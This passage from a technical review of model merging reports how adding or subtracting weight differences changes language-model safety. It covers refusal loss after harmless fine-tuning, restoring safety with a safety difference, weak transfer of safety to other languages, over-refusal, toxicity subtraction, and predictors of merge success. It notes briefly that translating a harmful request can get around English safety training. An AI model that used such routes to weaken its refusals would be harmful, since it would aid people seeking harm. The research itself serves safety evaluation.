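With Qwen2.5 7B, adding the chat difference to a code specialist made it safer and hardly affected its coding. Adding it to a mathematics specialist made that model less safe and worse at mathematics. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to parameter changes, but this doesn't explain why safety fell too. A poor match between the chat and mathematics differences could explain both losses. Yang and colleagues also used a model built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B in their failed merge of reasoning and safety.

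Safety also depends on how much of the chat difference is present. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) moved two chat models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, step by step back toward their base models, which amounts to shrinking the chat difference. Safety scores on the toxicity test ToxiGen fell to about the level of the base models, between 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. The chat difference therefore affects what a model will write much more than the knowledge it contains.

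The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. This doesn't follow, because base models are bad at carrying out requests. A merged model could follow instructions well but no longer refuse many harmful requests, which would make it more useful than the base model to someone who wants help causing harm.

### When a new skill weakens refusals

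Fine-tuning a safe chat model on harmless data can make it less safe. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B Chat on code, on mathematics, and on general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi. Full fine-tuning on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, from 22.7% to 31.4%, but it also raised the share of unsafe replies to 550 harmful questions from 2.2% to 12.9%. GSM8K contains no harmful requests, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the loss of safety.

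Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the change from this kind of fine-tuning as

τ_observed = τ_skill − aτ_safety

where a is the amount of safety training that fine-tuning has undone. If this is right, anyone who adds τ_observed to another safe model also adds the loss of safety. Adding bτ_safety to the fine-tuned model should reduce the loss from a to a − b. They used b = 0.5 for every model and also tried applying DARE to the fine-tuning changes first. The averages over the five kinds of training data were:

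| Unsafe replies | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 33.6% | 22.2% |
| After adding the safety difference | 13.2% | 4.7% |
| The same, with DARE | 12.2% | 4.3% |

Adding the safety difference removed most of the damage, and DARE improved the result only slightly. Bhardwaj and colleagues had used some of the test questions when preparing the safety difference, so a second test on unrelated topics is a fairer check. In that test, adding the safety difference with DARE lowered the share of unsafe replies from 18.2% to 5.4% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 10.6% to 2.2% after full fine-tuning. They report that this reduced task performance by about 2.4% with LoRA and 0.5% with full fine-tuning.

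Later work confirms that training on harmless data can damage safety and gives a possible reason. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that the training examples with the largest gradients did the most harm and pushed models back toward their pretrained behaviour. A base model has had no refusal training, so a chat model that drifts back toward it can lose refusals while it gains a skill. Leaving out the high-gradient examples preserved more of the safety training, and the models still learned the tasks well. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) looked at factuality, social harm and the stability of a model's opinions, among other things, and found that fine-tuning changed some much more than others, a difference that a single safety score can miss.

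Developers can also limit the damage without any safety data. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merges the weights from before and after fine-tuning. In the simplest case, this multiplies τ_observed by a number between 0 and 1, which reduces both the skill and the safety loss. The method works if the model still does the task well with this smaller change, and the paper reports that it did for several tasks and models.

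Merging several finished models can compromise safety if one of them is misaligned, even when the others are aligned. Hammoud and colleagues showed this in 2024, according to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026).

### Safety in other languages

Restoring safety worked less well outside English. On a Vietnamese version of the 550 questions, Llama 2 Chat gave unsafe replies to 10.2%. Full fine-tuning raised this to 45.5%, and the safety difference brought it down only to 24.1%. In Chinese, the figures with LoRA were 15.3%, 55.1% and 37.8%. (For two other conditions, Bhardwaj and colleagues print identical results to the last digit, probably a copying error.)

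In *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether merging models combines safety with general ability better than training on mixed data does. They trained separate copies of the multilingual model Aya 23 8B on safety examples, on general requests, and on a mixture with 15% safety examples, then merged the safety and general models. The table shows results after training on pairs of better and worse answers, averaged over English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. GPT-4 judged both measures. SLERP averages two models' weights along an arc instead of a straight line.

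| | Reduction in harmful replies | Comparisons won against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Mixed data | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Averaging | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE with TIES | 55.9% | 78.5% |

Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging models works better than training on mixed data, and that SLERP gives the best balance. But the model trained only on safety examples beat the mixed-data model on both measures, so the mixture was a weak baseline. The safety-only model also reduced harm by ten points more than SLERP, with a win rate only three points lower. The ranking of the four merging methods also varied. TIES reduced harm the least when the merged models had only had supervised fine-tuning.

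A more recent comparison, by Shin and Hwang, covers Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. They merged language experts with an English safety expert trained on only 2,000 examples. The table shows the share of unsafe replies, as judged by Gemma 3 27B.

| Unsafe replies (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, four languages | Qwen3 8B, four languages | Qwen3 8B, Korean | Qwen3 8B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 46.0 | 41.4 | 10.7 | 72.9 |
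| Language training only | 53.9 | 51.9 | 44.6 | 73.4 |
| English safety training only | 24.2 | 41.3 | 6.6 | 75.8 |
| Both in one training run | 38.7 | 42.7 | 11.4 | 73.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 34.9 | 42.5 | 14.0 | 77.5 |
| Layers chosen by size of change | 31.4 | 38.1 | 6.4 | 74.3 |

Merging clearly beat mixed training for Llama, but task arithmetic and mixed training were almost equal for Qwen3. The 2024 conclusion therefore holds only for some models and methods. Language training alone made both models less safe on average, as Bhardwaj and colleagues had found with Llama 2.

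English safety training cut Qwen3's unsafe replies in English from 21.9% to 1.9%, but it didn't help in Swahili, even in the model that received the training. The weight difference therefore had no Swahili benefit to transfer, so the Swahili result isn't a failure of merging. The level of risk in Swahili is uncertain, because Gemma rated 72.9% of the original chat model's Swahili replies unsafe, while a second judge, Qwen3Guard, rated only 27.2% unsafe. Qwen3Guard's ratings also showed no Swahili benefit from the English safety training.

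*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) explains how two languages can use the same parameters for safety without sharing the benefit of training. Take English and Swahili as an example, and let g_E and g_S be the gradients of the safety loss in each. An English training step of size η, restricted by a mask m to certain parameters, changes the Swahili loss by approximately

−η g_S · (m ⊙ g_E)

The Swahili loss falls only if the two gradients point in similar directions on those parameters. If they are unrelated, the step barely changes the loss, and if they conflict, the loss rises. The paper concludes that overlap isn't enough and that training also needs examples in the weaker language.

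The result also depends on the model. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) strengthened refusals with a rank-one weight change calculated from English or Arabic prompts, and tested each change in both languages. The changes transferred less well between languages in Yi-6B-Chat than in other models, especially on Arabic prompts. Zamir and colleagues, who merged chat models with Māori and Chichewa experts, suggest building separate guard models for individual languages because people can get around English safety training by translating a harmful request.

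### Refusing too much

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful prompts, so researchers also have to count how often it refuses harmless ones. Otherwise, they may mistake a less useful model for a safer one.

Choudhary and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B. They trained one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. They then merged the two with equal weights.

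| | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

DARE with TIES produced the merged model that best resisted jailbreaks. However, that model refused 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the starting model, and had lost the ability to grade harm.

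The two weight differences were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other overall. The refusal difference was four to five times as long in every layer, and Choudhary and colleagues think it overwhelmed the grading difference. To test this, they retrained the refusal model on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, to match the amount used for the grading model. DARE with TIES then kept more of the grading ability (20.0%) but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The other methods still lost nearly all the grading ability, so unequal amounts of data can't be the whole cause. Scaling the original differences to the same length would be a cleaner test.

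With four grades, random guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores below 1% is probably not producing grades in the expected form. The grading model's perfect score on harmless prompts is misleading because it had learned to reply with a grade, which counts as not refusing but doesn't help the user. A good test has to check that the answers to harmless prompts are useful.

Other work suggests that the problem isn't limited to this small model. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that existing merging methods did not resolve the conflict between making a model safe and keeping it from refusing too often. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that a merged model can write badly in places even when its average scores improve.

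### Subtracting toxicity

Subtracting a toxicity difference worked well in GPT-2 but had mixed results in the later Llama 2 7B. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025), subtracting the whole difference from Llama 2 7B reduced toxicity greatly on one test but only slightly on another, and it lowered scores on unrelated tasks.

They suspected that the toxicity difference contained changes common to many kinds of fine-tuning, which the model needs for other things. To find these shared changes, they compared it with the differences from seven unrelated Llama 2 models, trained on material such as physics books and ordinary instructions. For each weight matrix, a standard decomposition of a difference W_i gives a matrix U_i whose columns are the output directions that W_i can affect. The projection P_i = U_iU_iᵀ keeps the part of any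 vector along those directions and removes the rest.

Applying the projections for several differences one after another leaves a direction nearly unchanged only if all the differences affect it. Damirchi and colleagues counted a direction as shared if it kept more than 85% of its length. If P_shared projects onto the shared directions, what remains of the toxicity difference is

τ_unique = τ − P_shared τ

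and they subtracted a multiple of this from the model.

| | ToxiGen (lower is better) | RealToxicityPrompts (lower is better) | Average of four control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole difference subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

Subtracting only the unique part reduced toxicity much more and did less damage. The unique part depends on which other models are in the comparison, so it isn't a fixed property of toxicity. The control scores fell fastest when the comparison included only two models. Model Surgery, which uses the model's activations to choose which rows of its matrices to edit, did about as well overall. The control tests cover mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and answering questions in several languages, so they don't measure whether the edited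 model avoids harmless discussion of sensitive subjects.

In *Safety Arithmetic* (2024), subtracting a harm difference from Llama 2's weights alone lowered the success rate of harmful prompts from 42.4% to 24.9%. The full method, which also steers the activations, lowered it to 11.8%. According to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, strong subtraction often makes a model less fluent and worse at its tasks, while cautious merging may leave the unwanted behaviour in place.

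Subtracting from activations has a similar drawback. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user states. A stronger fixed subtraction made the models less sycophantic but also worse at other tasks. Applying the subtraction to individual experts, sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens, made GSM8K accuracy collapse almost at once.

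### Whether safety is a separate component

Some methods assume that the changes responsible for safety can be separated from the rest. *LSSF* (2026) divides a safety difference into a low-rank part that affects safety and another part that mostly harms general performance. It then adds only the low-rank part to a fine-tuned model to restore its safety.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five Llama and Qwen models and found no evidence that safety training changes a model along directions specific to safety. They took the strongest directions of the difference between each base model and its aligned version. Harmful training and mathematics training had equal shares of their changes along these directions, whereas harmful training should have had a larger share if the directions were specific to safety. Keeping only the part of a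 change along these directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, whether the effect was better mathematics or more harmful replies. Any change along these directions seems to affect the model strongly.

They also tried to remove harmful effects from a model trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples. Deleting the part of the change along the alignment directions reduced the model's harmfulness no faster than deleting random parts did, and it reduced mathematical ability more. The interaction that Zhu and colleagues measured between code and safety differences is further evidence that safety isn't isolated from other abilities.

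A defender of safety differences could reply that adding one differs from filtering a subspace. A subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it, so a filter treats changes toward and away from safety alike. Addition moves the model in one chosen direction, so it can make the model safer even if other abilities use the same parameters, as long as the side effects are small. One of Bhardwaj and colleagues' models, which was fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, stayed close to its original task performance until the coefficient of the safety difference reached about 1. By then, it was roughly as safe as Llama 2 Chat.

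But another measurement by Ponkshe and colleagues raises doubts about why addition works. Among the pairs of useful, harmful and safety changes, the overlap between harmful and safety changes was never the highest and was sometimes the lowest. If harmful training simply reversed safety training, the two should change the model along much the same directions. The equation with −aτ_safety is therefore probably too simple, at least for harmful training. Adding a safety difference may restore the model's refusals through different parameter changes, without undoing the ones that weakened them.

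## Predicting whether a transfer will work

Adding a weight difference takes minutes, but finding out what the combined model can do takes a full round of tests, and there can be many candidates to test. Merging four models one after another, with a choice of three methods at each step, allows 648 possible plans. Several studies from 2026 therefore look for measurements that predict the result before anyone tests the combined model.

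### The mergeability score

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, define a mergeability score for a single weight difference τ:

S(τ) = average of f(θ_base + M(τ, τ₁, …, τₘ))

Here M is a merging method, τ₁ to τₘ are randomly chosen parameter differences from the same base model, and f measures how well the merged model does the task τ was trained for. The average is over several random choices of τ₁ to τₘ.

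Their first experiment used single facts. They gave Llama 3.2 3B 1,931 multiple-choice questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions about people, places and other entities. The model got 1,107 right. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on the entity's Wikipedia page, and they kept the 639 adapters that corrected the answer. They merged each of these with 50 others, repeating the merge five or ten times, and recorded how often the answer stayed correct. Most merges used KNOTS, a method that aligns LoRA adapters before combining them. This rate varied more between adapters than it would have if every adapter had been equally likely to keep its answer correct.

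The second experiment used 81 public adapters for Mistral 7B, each at least 99% accurate on its own task. Rahamim and colleagues merged each adapter with ten others, and f was the accuracy on that adapter's task after merging.

### Abilities the base model nearly had

In both experiments, abilities survived transfer best when the base model nearly had them already. For PopQA, the score tended to be higher when the base model had given the correct answer almost as much probability as the most probable wrong answer. The same trend appeared in Qwen2.5 3B, including after full fine-tuning. Among the Mistral adapters, scores tended to be higher when the base model was more accurate.

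Part of the Mistral result follows from the definition of f, which measures the accuracy that remains after merging, not the share of the gain that remains. If an adapter raises accuracy from 90% to 99% and merging removes its effect entirely, f is still 0.90. If another adapter raises accuracy from 20% to 99% and keeps half its gain, f is only about 0.60. PopQA is better evidence because the base model had answered all those questions incorrectly. The PopQA result probably occurs because merging 51 adapters weakens each one, and questions the base model nearly got right need only a small change to be answered correctly.

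The trend doesn't always hold, even in PopQA. It disappeared when Rahamim and colleagues merged Qwen's LoRA adapters by simple averaging. They think this may be because few adapters then had intermediate scores. When they merged only about five adapters, those with higher scores didn't reliably survive better. An ordinary transfer combines two differences, so a score measured in merges of 51 may be of little use for predicting whether one will work.

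They also tried using the base model's accuracy to choose coefficients. In a merge of four tasks, they gave larger coefficients to the two tasks the base model did badly on. Those two kept more of their accuracy than with equal coefficients, and the other two lost little or nothing.

### Whether mergeability belongs to the update

Rahamim and colleagues conclude that mergeability is mainly a property of the update itself. They merged PopQA adapters that had a score of 1 with groups of low-scoring, middling and high-scoring partners, and the accuracy of the chosen adapters stayed nearly constant.

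But these adapters had already survived every random merge, so they were the least likely to be sensitive to their partners. An adapter with a score of 0.4 survived some merges and failed in others, although the base model, the question and the number of partners stayed the same, so the choice of partners must have affected the result. The partners were also all alike, since each corrected one fact by changing one matrix.

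Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that a merge's success depends on the merging method and the partner task. They fine-tuned two CLIP image classifiers on each of 20 tasks and merged the models for all 190 pairs of tasks, using five methods. For each pair, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on that task, and averaged the two results. They tried to predict this average from a weighted sum of 28 measurements of the two fine-tuned models, including angles, distances, activations and gradients.

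To test the prediction on unseen tasks, they left out all 19 pairs that involved one task, fitted the weights on the remaining 171, and repeated this for every task. The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the method and classifier. The correlation averaged 0.54 for the larger classifier, which means the predictions explained about 30% of the variation in results.

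The best predictors differed between methods. On average, two methods shared 64.0% of their five most important measurements and agreed on the sign of 79.3% of the 28 weights. Averaging, DARE and TSV-Merge had the same top five, while task arithmetic and TIES shared a different top five. Only two measurements were in both lists. For two models, averaging is the same as task arithmetic with λ = 0.5, so the contrast between those two methods can come only from the size of λ. The variation between methods therefore comes partly from how much of each parameter difference the developer adds.

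The two studies differ in more than their conclusions. Rahamim and colleagues merged 11 or 51 language-model updates at a time, mostly with one method, and scored one update at a time. Zhou and colleagues merged two image classifiers at a time and averaged the result over both tasks. Both can be right. The result for models A and B can be written as

result(A, B) = a_A + a_B + c_AB

where a_A and a_B are each model's general tendency to survive merging and c_AB is specific to the pair. Averaging over many random partners, as the mergeability score does, estimates a_A and mostly cancels c_AB. Zhou and colleagues studied the whole sum. They don't report how large c_AB is, though they could estimate it by fitting one number per task to their 190 results and looking at what remains.

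Other experiments on language models support each side. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned eight models on eight language tasks and merged the eight versions of each model with five methods. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on a set of pronoun puzzles fell with every method, from 78.9% to between 16.9% and 43.7%, while accuracy on sentiment classification stayed above 94% with four of the five. The loss of accuracy varied significantly with the task (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) but not with the method (p = 0.575). However, the method can't be irrelevant, because Qwen2.5 7B lost an average of 62.6% of its accuracy with DARE and only 17.0% with task arithmetic. The test of the methods did not control for the large differences between tasks, which makes an effect of the method harder to detect.

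Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026), in *SimMerge*, found that the best merging method depends on the pair of models. In 240 merges of 7B language models, linear averaging was best 96 times, SLERP 88 times and TIES 56 times. They trained a small neural network on these results to choose a method from measurements of the two models. On 60 new pairs, its choices closed 65.0% of the gap between a model without the relevant specialist training and the specialist, compared with 41.8% for always using linear averaging. The same network also improved merges of three 111B models without retraining. The new pairs could include models from the training pairs, so this is an easier test than leaving out a whole task. The network only ranks the available methods, and the two-model merges it chose still scored 14.5% below the specialist on average.

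### Gradients and activations

The distance between gradients was the most consistent predictor of how well a merge would work in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. They calculated the gradient of each fine-tuned model's loss on ten images per task, then measured how far apart the two gradients were. A larger distance predicted a worse merge with all five methods and both classifiers. Leaving out the gradient measurements lowered the correlation on unseen tasks by 0.15 for one classifier and 0.13 for the other, more than leaving out any other group of measurements.

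They describe this as gradient alignment, but the distance between gradients also depends on their lengths. Cosine similarity, which measures only alignment, got less than a tenth of the weight and had almost no correlation with success on its own. The distance also correlated only weakly by itself, between −0.06 and −0.26 in the larger classifier, so it is mainly useful combined with other measurements. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned new models with a penalty on large gradients, the merged models' relative accuracy rose by only 0.41 points on average.

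Cao and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models on the same few examples from every task and measured the distance between their last-layer activations. In 28 pairs of Qwen2.5 3B models, this distance correlated significantly with the accuracy lost in merging for four of the five merging methods. Four measures of conflict between the weights, including cosine similarity, did not correlate significantly with the lost accuracy.

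A large distance between two models' activations doesn't make a good merge impossible. The geometric argument against merging such models is that if their activations are a distance Δ apart, the merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from those of one of them. But this applies when all the models process the same inputs. A merge of a mathematics model and a translation model needs to behave like the first only on mathematics and like the second only on translation.

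Cao and colleagues also used the measurement to replace one task in a group of eight. The worst loss fell from 70.8% to 17.8% with one replacement and to 19.1% with another. But they already knew the removed task had collapsed, so this was only partly a prediction.

### Angles and lengths

Angles between weight differences have predicted success poorly. In the 190 image pairs, cosine similarity between the differences had a correlation of at most 0.08 with success. Simple summaries of the weights had also failed to predict the order in Zhu and colleagues' eight comparisons.

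In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for adapters on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained adapters on different subjects from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and merged two or three at a time using two methods, one that averaged the adapters directly and one that averaged their directions separately from their lengths. The angle between adapters helped predict whether the two methods would give the same result, but not whether the merged model would be good. This is weak evidence, because the merged models answered only about 0.5% of questions correctly with Llama and 1.2% with Mistral, so there was hardly any success to predict.

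*Mostly Reading* (2026) explains why small cosines between LoRA adapters are especially uninformative. An adapter's two thin matrices usually start from different random values in each training run, so two adapters that receive identical gradients can end up nearly orthogonal. Among 11,175 pairs of adapters trained on different documents, every cosine was between 0.004 and 0.013. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) also cautions that a low cosine doesn't establish that two adapters work independently.

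Length is a better guide, but mainly to severe failures. For the PopQA adapters, the correlation between length and mergeability score was only 0.10. Among the Mistral adapters, those with scores below 0.2 had an average length of 1.15, while the higher-scoring groups averaged 0.57 to 0.73. Length didn't distinguish among those higher-scoring groups.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, built a warning from the weights alone. For K fine-tuned models, they calculate

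score = c·√(I/K)

where c multiplies the average of the weight differences and I is the variance of the changes across the models, averaged over the parameters. If two models change a parameter by 0.6 and −0.4, the variance is 0.25. If they change it by 0.3 and 0.5, it is only 0.01. The formula treats disagreement between models as random noise, which averaging reduces and c scales.

Lee and colleagues tested 22 merges from four model families. Seven did serious damage, and the other fifteen stayed within about a point of the base model or improved on it. A fixed threshold flagged five of the seven and none of the others. The total size of the changes ranked the merges about as well as the variance did, while measures of sign conflict tended to rank them backwards. These results are compatible with the weak correlations for length above, because the PopQA adapters all came from the same training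 recipe and had similar lengths, whereas Lee and colleagues' scores differed by a factor of more than 2,000.

With the threshold fixed, the researchers predicted the outcomes of 14 merges before testing them, and 12 predictions were correct. Nine of the merges were harmless, so always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times. The score improved on that by catching three of the five harmful merges. It missed a merge of mathematics and finance models, which scored 37.0% on a set of general benchmarks where the base model scored 68.1%, and a merge of two code models, which scored 39.3%. Four of the five harmful merges that it caught involved a Qwen2.5 code model, so the evidence covers fewer kinds of failure than the count suggests.

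One of the 14 predictions concerned continued pretraining. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5 1.5B on Japanese text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them was harmless. After another billion at five times the learning rate, the score passed the threshold, and the merged model fell 20.3 points below the base, as predicted. Both copies had kept improving on their own text, so the problem did not show in their separate results.

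### What each predictor requires

| Predictor | What it requires | Tests on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's knowledge | Labelled examples and the base model | The trend recurred in other models, but nobody used it to predict new merges |
| Angle between differences | Weights only | Little or no correlation in the pairs tested |
| Variance score | Weights only | 12 of 14 predictions correct |
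| Distance between activations | A few examples, without labels | Two replacements of a task that had failed |
| Gradients with other measurements | Labelled examples and gradient calculations | Unseen tasks, image classifiers only |
| Network that chooses a method | Weights, unlabelled examples and results from earlier merges | 60 new pairs and a larger model |

These tests also predict different things. The variance score predicts whether a merge will damage the base model's general performance, so a merge that added almost nothing to the base would count as harmless even though it transferred no ability.

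### Survival in a merge and transfer to a changed base

Adding chat ability to a language-adapted model also merges two differences from one base, but these studies mostly test each ability on the kind of input used to train it, so they wouldn't reveal that a merged model can chat in English but not in Tamil. The variance threshold doesn't directly apply to such a transfer either, because Lee and colleagues usually shrink the longer difference to match the shorter and then add a quarter of each, whereas a chat transfer often adds both in full.

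Transferring a difference to a new version of a model resembles these tests even less, because the donor and recipient have different bases. In the experiments on model versions, the distance between checkpoints and the alignment of distillation differences roughly correlated with success, but neither study used these measures to predict new transfers. If existing knowledge helps here as it did in PopQA, it is probably the recipient's knowledge that matters, since the recipient has to use the added change.

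The earlier first-order formula suggests another predictor. A developer with a few good answers in the target language could calculate the gradient of the recipient's loss on them, ∇L(θ_recipient), and then

∇L(θ_recipient)·τ

If the result is negative, adding a small enough multiple of τ will lower the loss on those examples. This check takes one gradient calculation and doesn't require building the combined model, but its prediction could easily be wrong at λ = 1, where the formula is less reliable. The Llama 3.1 merges by Valero and colleagues would be a demanding test because the same chat difference helped in Basque but hurt in Galician.
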